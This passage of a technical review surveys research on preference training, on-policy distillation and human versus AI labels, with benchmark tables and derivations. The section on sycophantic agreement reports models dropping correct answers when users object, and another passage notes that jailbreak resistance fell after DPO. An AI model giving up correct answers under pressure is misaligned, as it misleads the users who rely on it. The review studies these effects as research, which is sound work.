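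Llama-3 provides the clearest evidence that feedback can add something beyond copying a stronger writer. After two rounds of training on its own responses, its score had risen from 24.6 to 44.5. No other model wrote any of that text, so the new information must have come from PairRM's labels. Sun and colleagues' main experiments don't include SFT on answers from a much stronger model, or SFT on the student's own winning responses, which would use the same labels without DPO. The result therefore supports using a critic, but it doesn't establish that preference training is the best way to use one.

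### On-policy distillation

A strong model can also score each token of a single student response. This is called on-policy distillation, and it is used to train several open models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe the method. The student writes a response $\hat y$ to a prompt. The teacher reads it and computes, at each position $t$, the probability that it would have given to the student's next token $\hat y_t$ after the same preceding text $\hat y_{<t}$. Training then lowers the loss

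$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}{\pi_T(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the loss, and training makes it less likely. In a response of 1,000 tokens the student receives 1,000 scores, where a preference pair would give it one label. The student also gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, whereas SFT shows it only what the teacher would write.

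The teacher here does a critic's job, and the mathematics makes the overlap exact. Suppose the reward in the reinforcement learning objective is $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The reference model then cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T).$$

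On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with a reward that is high when the teacher assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does.

A teacher with higher test scores doesn't always help. Li and colleagues trained a student, JustRL-1.5B, that had already improved at maths through reinforcement learning. Its teacher, R1-Distill-7B, was a larger model from the same family that had slightly higher scores but had not gone through that training. The student lost nearly all its gains from reinforcement learning, just as it did when its own earlier version was the teacher. In another test, a 7B teacher improved a 1.5B student much more if the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student has not, and that test scores are a poor guide to whether it has.

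Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, reversed the roles of the same two models. JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3 on AIME 2024, became the teacher of R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50, as one would expect from copying a weaker model. Feng and colleagues then rewarded the student for following the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher:

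$$\Delta_T(y\mid x) = \log\pi_T(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{T_0}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_{T_0}$ is the teacher before its reinforcement learning. A penalty kept the student close to its starting point. The student's score rose to 63.1 on AIME 2024, and from 40.5 to 48.8 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B, which started 21 points above the teacher on AIME 2024, still gained five points there.

This works because, in the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, a fully trained teacher's $\Delta_T$ equals the reward that trained it, divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. The difference between the two versions of the small model therefore shows which behaviour earned reward, and the student can learn from that difference without inheriting the small model's other weaknesses. The student's best policy is its starting policy multiplied by a power of $\pi_T/\pi_{T_0}$. DPO's best policy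 has the same form when the chosen responses come from the teacher after reinforcement learning and the rejected ones come from the teacher before it.

Feng and colleagues call their method distillation, but it passes on feedback, most of which originally came from automatic checks of maths answers. The teacher was weaker than the student, so a stronger teacher can't explain the gain. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.4 points is about two problems. But all three students that Feng and colleagues trained with this teacher improved on both years' tests.

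A critic can also be used in distillation to improve the teacher's scores. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) trained agents on multi-turn tasks in text environments. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B was both teacher and student. Ordinary on-policy distillation should have no effect here, because the teacher and student start with the same probabilities for every token. The student's success rate hardly changed in two of the three environments. In the third, ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, it rose from 43.4% to 49.9%, possibly because of chance variation in a single training run.

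Zhao and Yu then had the teacher take over from points in the student's attempts and finish each task eight times. They used a check to select a completion that seemed to succeed, and had the teacher rescore the student's tokens given that completion. They trained a copy of the teacher to give these scores without seeing the completion. With this copy as teacher, the student reached 72.7% on ALFWorld and gained 14 to 24 points in the other two environments.

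The check can be a vote among the attempts, the true result of the task, or a language model's verdict. When a 9B teacher trained the 4B student on ALFWorld, the student reached a success rate of 82.6% with the language model's verdicts and 85.9% with the true results, compared with 65.8% under ordinary on-policy distillation. The verdicts are AI feedback in the usual sense, although the student receives them only through the teacher's token scores. No larger model took part in the self-taught runs, so their gains came from the extra attempts and the check that selected among them.

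## Experiments with preference pairs from weaker models

Experiments by Geng and colleagues are the strongest published evidence against the view that preference training works only by getting students to copy better text. If that view were right, preference training could not help a student whose training pairs contained nothing better than its own answers. Geng and colleagues tested this prediction with ordinary DPO. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that a student can learn from the quality gap between two responses even if SFT on the better one would make the student worse.

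### Weak responses from UltraFeedback

The team first discarded every UltraFeedback response from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B and left Vicuna-33B as the strongest model. The two students, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had ratings of 1,103 and 1,176. The team then trained each student with SFT on the chosen responses and, in a separate run, with DPO on the pairs.

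| Student (average of eight tests) | Before | After SFT on the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8B student's IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9 and its AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO on pairs containing the same text did no harm overall and may have helped a little, although the 0.6-point gain could be chance. Zephyr's one-epoch comparison showed a similar pattern, but its pairs still included GPT-4's responses.

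This first experiment removes strong text without removing the strong critic, because GPT-4's scores still determined which response was the chosen one.

### Reversed and equal pairs

DPO might also improve a model for reasons unrelated to which response is better. To check, Geng and colleagues ran an experiment in which "better" meant having more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include some. The team trained it on answers with two or three.

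| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred over another three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the amount of bold text in the student's responses towards the amount in the training data. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past anything in the data, until almost every word was bold. The formula for DPO's optimal policy predicts this kind of overshoot at small values of $\beta$. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reversed the effect, and pairs with equal amounts of bold text had almost no effect, so the preference itself must have caused the change.

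The second control used real answers, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses to 50,000 prompts with those of the 3B model, so that no chosen response was better than the 8B model's own. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight tests. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. All three results are in the expected direction, but the differences are about a point or less, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

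A later experiment makes small gains like these harder to interpret. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled maths answers from Nemotron-4B and used them for DPO on the larger Nemotron-8B, comparing all four combinations of right and wrong answers on the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Even pairs with a wrong answer preferred over a right one helped. The paper concludes that correctness contributes to the gain but does not dominate it. The preferred wrong answers may have been better in some other way, such as clearer reasoning, but part of the gain could also come from an effect that any DPO run on this data would have.

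### Matching Tülu 3 without a strong critic

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on the original preference prompts with new responses. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The larger model's response always counted as better, so they used no critic.

| Preference data | Average of 11 tests |
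|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as critic | 63.0 |

The best of the weak pairs matched data that relied on 70B-class writers and GPT-4o. The 0.4-point lead shouldn't count for much, because the team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and dataset sizes, then ran five random seeds and kept the best run. The Tülu 3 team had also picked the best of several seeds, so a tie is the fairest reading.

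Using a strong critic to label the weak pairs did not improve results either. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised the average of a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training that student on its original preference data gave 54.8.

Model size is a less reliable guide to which response is better on some other tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. Exact matching could separate the two responses in only about a fifth of pairs. In most of the rest, both responses were wrong. Among the pairs it could separate, the size rule agreed with the known answers 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

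### The strength of the 3B teachers

The claim that no stronger teacher was involved is based on Qwen 2.5 3B and the student having almost the same average score, but their scores on individual tests are very different.

| Test | Student before DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student after Qwen pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Student after Llama pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
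| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 61.1 |

In competition maths, the teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, scores twice as high as the student. The student gained 11.4 points on MATH and still finished 20 points below Qwen, so imitation could explain the whole gain. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and may have done so with Qwen 2.5 3B. If so, its responses would pass on some of a larger model's ability to the student.

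The results with the Llama pairs partly address this objection. These pairs helped too, even though Llama 3.2 3B is worse than the student on average and on seven of the 11 tests. But it is better on the other four (MATH, AlpacaEval, IFEval and TruthfulQA), which account for almost four-fifths of the total gain. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a better test of the objection because it beats the student only on MATH. The next table separates the tests on which a model that wrote chosen responses was better than the student from the rest.

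| Preference pairs | Mean gain where the chosen model was better | Mean gain where it was no better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 8.1 (7 tests) | 2.6 (4 tests) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 8.4 (4 tests) | 1.3 (7 tests) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 8.7 (1 test) | 1.4 (10 tests) |

The numbers in the right-hand column are hard to explain by imitation, but they are much smaller than those in the middle column. This difference doesn't show that imitation produced most of the gain, because the student may have had more room to improve on the four tests in the Llama row. The original Tülu 3 data raised scores on those four by an average of 12.6 points and on the other seven by 1.9.

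The best evidence comes from GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2 on it, ten points below the student, yet its pairs raised the student to 79.8. Copying a worse solver should not produce that gain. The student may already have been able to solve many of these problems and learned to work more carefully. In some pairs from the two larger Qwen models, the team found that the 3B model wrote out its reasoning while the 1.5B model gave only an answer. A preference for writing out the steps could help a student that is better at the steps than either teacher.

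### SFT on a 72B model's responses

Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, using 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5 to measure the quality gaps. The student's results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

Two datasets with very good chosen responses made the student worse. Their chosen responses came from the 72B model, and their rejected responses came from the 32B and 14B models. During training on these pairs, the student's probabilities fell for both the chosen and the rejected responses. The team suspects that DPO was teaching the student to avoid good answers, since even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

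For comparison, the team ran SFT on each Qwen model's responses. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the student, and stronger Qwen models produced larger gains. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's responses did. In the earlier decomposition, this makes $S_{\text{pref}} - S_{\text{strong}}$ positive, the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found for Mistral 7B.

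A difference between the students could explain the reversal. Sharma and colleagues started from base models, whereas Geng and colleagues started from a model that had already been through Tülu 3's SFT on strong data. Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may have reduced the benefit of more SFT. Their selection of results also slightly favoured DPO, because they reported the better of two datasets with chosen responses from a 3B model, but had only one dataset for SFT on the 72B model's responses.

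### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI ran into the same limit with SFT when it built Olmo 3, its 2025 family of open models. It first trained the reasoning versions with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered scores. The institute instead paired responses from Qwen3 32B with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on 200,000 prompts.

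| Test | Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT → DPO | Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |

The teacher was stronger this time too, since Qwen3 32B scores 80.8 on AIME 2024. But SFT and DPO both had access to its text, and only DPO raised the student's scores. This answers the stronger-teacher explanation more directly than most published recipes do, and the AIME and LiveCodeBench scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The result applies to a student that had probably learned most of what it could from imitation, so that bad responses from the 0.6B model evidently helped it more than another set of good ones.

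### A failure to reproduce the result

Other teams have found preference pairs that don't help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* used two sizes of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained with simulated search results. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B version's responses over the 3B version's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the broadest challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which has responses from many models and labels from a critic, and regenerated all the responses with one pair of models at a time.

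| Preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT | Change in average of four tests |
|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a critic | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 |

They repeated the comparison on other students. Four students with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gained an average of 0.1 to 0.8 points from the same five pairs, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 from the original data. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which they trained on only one of the pairs, lost three points.

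### How surface features reveal the label

Curci and colleagues think the two models' writing habits cause the problem. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the student can reduce the DPO loss by learning to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes an answer good.

Take a surface feature such as the use of bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the chosen and rejected models' responses that have it. Someone who guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

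$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_cp_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c-p_r).$$

If the rejected model uses the feature more often, the best guess is the opposite one, so the general formula has the absolute difference:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response in 75% of pairs without using the content of either. Only the chosen response has bullet points in $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$ of pairs, and random guessing is right in half of the 38% where the responses match, which adds 19%. More data doesn't help, because the same difference is present throughout the dataset.

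A feature can also look harmless overall but be informative within a subject. If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its coding answers and 30% of its maths answers, and the rejected model does the reverse, their overall rates could be equal. But the student can tell code from maths, so it could still correctly guess which model wrote an answer 75% of the time in each subject.

With many models, the signed differences can cancel out, because a model with a given habit will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. They won't cancel out if better models generally share the habit, as they might share a habit of writing longer answers.

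The team found large differences of this kind in their data. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original dataset. Length was almost no help in telling chosen from rejected responses in the OLMo2 pairs, but formatting was. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier that used 11 formatting features ranked chosen above rejected responses with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance. During DPO, students trained on single-pair data also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately, but they did no better on the tests.

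This evidence is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it. The team did not remove the surface features and retrain, because they considered this impractical with such varied data. Instead, they took responses from nine models in three tiers of ability and didn't use a critic. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but it barely changed for Mistral 7B. In most cases the original data still worked much better, perhaps because its critic compared the actual responses to each prompt.

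The formula also can't explain why single pairs worked so well for Geng and colleagues, whose datasets had one fixed chosen model and one fixed rejected model too.

### The transfer of sycophantic agreement

Differences between two models can also include behaviour that the student shouldn't learn. In safety tests by Geng and colleagues, the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B pairs and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. They suggest that the Qwen 3B pairs did worse because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model.

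In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a different behaviour, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then pushed back with 11 messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

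For Olmo 3's 7B instruction-following model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. About half of the model's preference data consisted of pairs in which a Qwen3 32B response was preferred over a Qwen3 0.6B response. The other half consisted of responses from many models, with GPT-4.1 as the critic. The team trained the SFT checkpoint on each half separately and on several variations.

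| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% |
| DPO, many models with GPT-4.1 as critic | 21.1% |
| DPO, all the data | 31.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The student trained on the single pair gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B, the teacher it was learning to prefer. Qwen3 32B's rate is 13.6% and Qwen3 0.6B's is 0.6%. The student's rate seems to have followed the ratio between the two teachers' rates, as the bold-heading student's did. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of that ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

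Larger models usually gave in more often, but in the OLMo2 family the 7B model gave in more often (46%) than the 32B model (27%). A student trained to prefer the 7B model's responses gave in 18% of the time, compared with 12% for one trained to prefer the 32B model's. This suggests that the teachers' behaviour matters, not just their size.

Almost none of the training text resembled the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and just 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the effect. In a similar experiment on Tülu 3's prompts, the rate rose from 11% to 27%, while the original Tülu 3 data had lowered it to 7%.

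Every first answer in the test was correct, so the test can't distinguish a model that flatters users from one that is generally willing to reconsider. That makes the word "sycophancy" a little strong. The result is useful evidence about DPO either way, because the change does not depend on a judge's preferences, it reverses when the labels are reversed, and SFT on the chosen responses produces less than half of it.

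### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The choice of tests doesn't explain why Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues got different results. Only Geng and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which accounts for about a third of their gain from the Qwen 3B pairs. But both teams used similar tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and two kinds of maths, and on those Geng and colleagues found an average gain of about nine points, while Curci and colleagues found none.

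The strength of the student relative to the rejected model probably matters more. The student OLMo2-1B-SFT scores 51.9 on GSM8K. In two of its five pairs, the rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a finished version of the same model that scores 67.5, and in a third they came from Gemma 2 9B, which scores 79.5. All three pairs lowered the student's average, while the two pairs with Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues saw similar harm when they paired the 72B model with the 32B and 14B ones. The explanation is incomplete, because even the two better pairs did far worse than the original data, and the OLMo2 pairs were the best for Qwen2-1.5B.

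Tuning may explain some of the rest. Geng and colleagues adjusted the amount of data and found that a subset usually worked slightly better than the full set. Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs and chose their settings on separate tests, which is a stricter procedure. They found that training on single-pair data was very sensitive to the learning rate, and some of their runs did not include the lowest rates. If the student learns the useful difference between two models before it learns their writing habits, the result could depend on when training stops. The theorem about two weak teachers also depends on stopping early.

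Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters much more than the gap, which conflicts less with the 21-pair experiment than it appears to. Both teams trained the same Tülu 3 student, and their best datasets gave AlpacaEval scores of 36.5 and 36.1. In the 21-pair experiment, chosen quality mattered a good deal below the student's own level but little above it, and the gap mattered up to a threshold. Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been above that threshold, and their chosen responses may often have been below the student's level. Their quality scores come from a different model, so the two scales can't be compared to check this.

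All the students in these experiments had already had SFT or full instruction training. None of the teams tried weak pairs on a student with much less SFT, such as Sharma and colleagues' Mistral 7B. SFT on a strong model's answers might still be the better choice for that student.

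## Experiments that compare human and AI labels

The experiments described so far mostly varied the text a student learned from, and models supplied nearly all the labels. A fair comparison of human and AI labels changes only the labeller, and Lee and colleagues came closest to this. Most other comparisons also change the critic's training, the responses or the prompts, so they are weaker evidence about labels.

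### Two sets of labels for the same responses

Lee and colleagues took public datasets in which people had chosen between two responses, and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. The summarisation dataset has 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the helpful dialogue dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons between replies from an AI assistant. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, by reinforcement learning.

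The students wrote their own responses during this last stage, so neither learned to reproduce the text in the pairs. Three human raters per prompt then ranked the finished students' responses.

| Comparison | Summarisation | Summarisation, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
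| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither kind of label had a clear advantage. Summaries averaged 132 characters after SFT, 164 after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback. Adjusting for length removes about half of the lead that both kinds of feedback had over SFT, but it hardly changes the comparison between them. On a third task, harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of responses harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT.

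The two runs differed in a few smaller details. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were plain choices. In summarisation, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, because each did slightly better with a different version. The team also used a language model to help choose which checkpoint of each student to keep, which may have favoured the student that had learned a language model's preferences. These details are unlikely to hide a large difference.

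The tie is a little surprising, because the reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting human choices. On held-out summaries, it agreed with people 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. In dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it is in training.

Another of their experiments supports this. They gave PaLM 2 Large either a short prompt or a longer one that defined a good summary and asked for reasoning first. The longer prompt led to a less accurate reward model (74.2%, against 77.9% for the short prompt), but raters preferred the student trained with it 59% of the time. This is only one pair of students, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that evaluate only the reward model.

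### A missing run and two smaller critics

PaLM 2 Large, which supplied the AI labels, was much bigger than the student. This complicates the comparison with SFT, though it doesn't undermine the finding that human and AI labels performed about equally well. The SFT student for summarisation had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote. Raters preferred each feedback-trained student's summaries to the Reddit users' about 80% of the time, so the Reddit users were a fairly weak teacher.

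Lee and colleagues report no run in which the student learned from PaLM 2 Large's own summaries, so they measured $S_{\text{pref}}$ and $S_{\text{weak}}$ but not $S_{\text{strong}}$. Raters preferred the student with AI feedback to the SFT student 71% of the time, but they might have preferred a student that imitated PaLM 2 Large even more often. Sharma and colleagues later found this pattern with GPT-4. The human-feedback run is a partial check because it gained just as much without a larger model, but it had the same weak SFT teacher.

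The team also ran two experiments without a larger critic. In the first, PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries, and raters preferred the resulting student to the SFT student 68% of the time. This was not significantly different from the 71% for the larger critic's student (p = 0.07). After adjustment for length, both critics' students had a win rate of 59%.

The small critic agreed with people on only 62.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the team swapped the two summaries. The team averaged the critic's probabilities across both orders, which probably kept many of its worst labels from having much effect. If the critic gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, each summary averages 0.5, and the reward model learns no preference from that pair.

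The critic in this experiment was an instruction-tuned version of the model, while the student had trained on Reddit summaries. The critic may therefore have written better summaries than the student, and SFT on those summaries might have helped as well.

The second experiment rules this out. For helpful dialogue, the critic and the student began as exactly the same checkpoint. There was no separate reward model. Instead, the critic rated each of the student's responses from 1 to 10, and the team used its average rating as the reward:

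$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

where $P(i \mid y,x)$ is the probability that the critic gives the rating $i$. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred this student to its starting point 66% of the time.

SFT on this critic's responses would on average have changed nothing, because the student would have been training on its own outputs. In the earlier decomposition, $S_{\text{strong}}$ equals $S_{\text{weak}}$ here, so the whole gain comes from preference training. The judge is also unlikely to explain the gain, since people did the rating. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI feedback can work without a stronger model, although it comes from one task and one fairly small model. The 66% can't be compared directly with the 63% for PaLM 2 Large, because the method of computing rewards changed too.

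### Small critics that learned from human labels

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, by Leitian Tao and Yixuan Li, also keeps the responses fixed. Tao and Li used about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Lee and colleagues also used for their dialogue data. They trained a small critic on the human labels for part of the data and had it label the rest. They then trained one student on the critic's labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs, using SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO.

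The critic's labels were therefore derived from human labels. OPT-125M sometimes gave better feedback than GPT-4, but it had been trained on this dataset, while GPT-4 had only been given a prompt. With the same training, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave feedback about as useful as OPT-125M's. The critic's size seems to have mattered less than learning what these annotators preferred.

The main judge was a reward model based on Mistral 7B, whose scores have no fixed maximum. Students based on OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 when trained with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of that difference is about 0.23, so the two kinds of label are indistinguishable for this student. The gap was larger when Mistral 7B was the student, at 7.90 with OPT-125M's labels and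 7.19 with human labels. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts for five students, and it chose the responses from each kind of label about half the time.

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, so even a tie is hard to explain at first. To investigate, Tao and Li trained the OPT-1.3B student on different subsets and randomly flipped human labels.

| Labels used to train the student | Agreement with human labels | Judge's score |
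|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 2.2 |
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| OPT-125M, only where it disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human, with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Human, only the flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

Random errors did far more harm than the critic's errors, although there were equally many of them. The judge's scores for the responses in the pairs show why. With human labels, the chosen response scored 1.52 points higher than the rejected one on average. Flipping 39.4% of labels at random would reduce this gap to

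$$(0.606 - 0.394)\times 1.52 \approx 0.32.$$

With OPT-125M's labels, the gap was still 1.23. The critic mostly disagreed with people when the two responses were about equally good, and in 44% of those disagreements the judge scored the critic's choice higher. A plain agreement rate counts a mistake on a near-tie the same as a mistake on an obvious pair, so it can make a critic look much worse than it is.

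The students also improved because the responses in the pairs were better than the untrained student's. The same judge scored those responses between about 4 and 6 on average, and the untrained student's at 2.2. Both students learned from this better text, so it doesn't bias the comparison of labels, but the rise from 2.2 to 4.84 is not all due to feedback. Learning from better text may also be why the student improved even on pairs where the critic and the people disagreed.

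### Comparisons of whole datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained Tülu 2's 13B model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and scored it on 11 tests in six categories. People labelled some of the datasets and models labelled others, but the prompts, responses and number of pairs also differed between datasets. The table shows the most relevant datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average | Average without safety |
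|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Nectar | A model | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
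| UltraFeedback, average of aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

The best dataset with AI labels beat the best one with human labels by 2.9 points. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the two AlpacaFarm datasets, where GPT-4's labels did 0.7 points better than human labels but covered twice as many preference pairs. Training on either dataset changed the student little.

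Safety scores account for part of the human datasets' poor results. Training on Chatbot Arena's votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. Without the safety tests, Chatbot Arena 2023 is the best of the human-labelled datasets and almost equals Nectar. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the annotators preferred and which answers score highly on the tests, as well as on whether the annotators were human.

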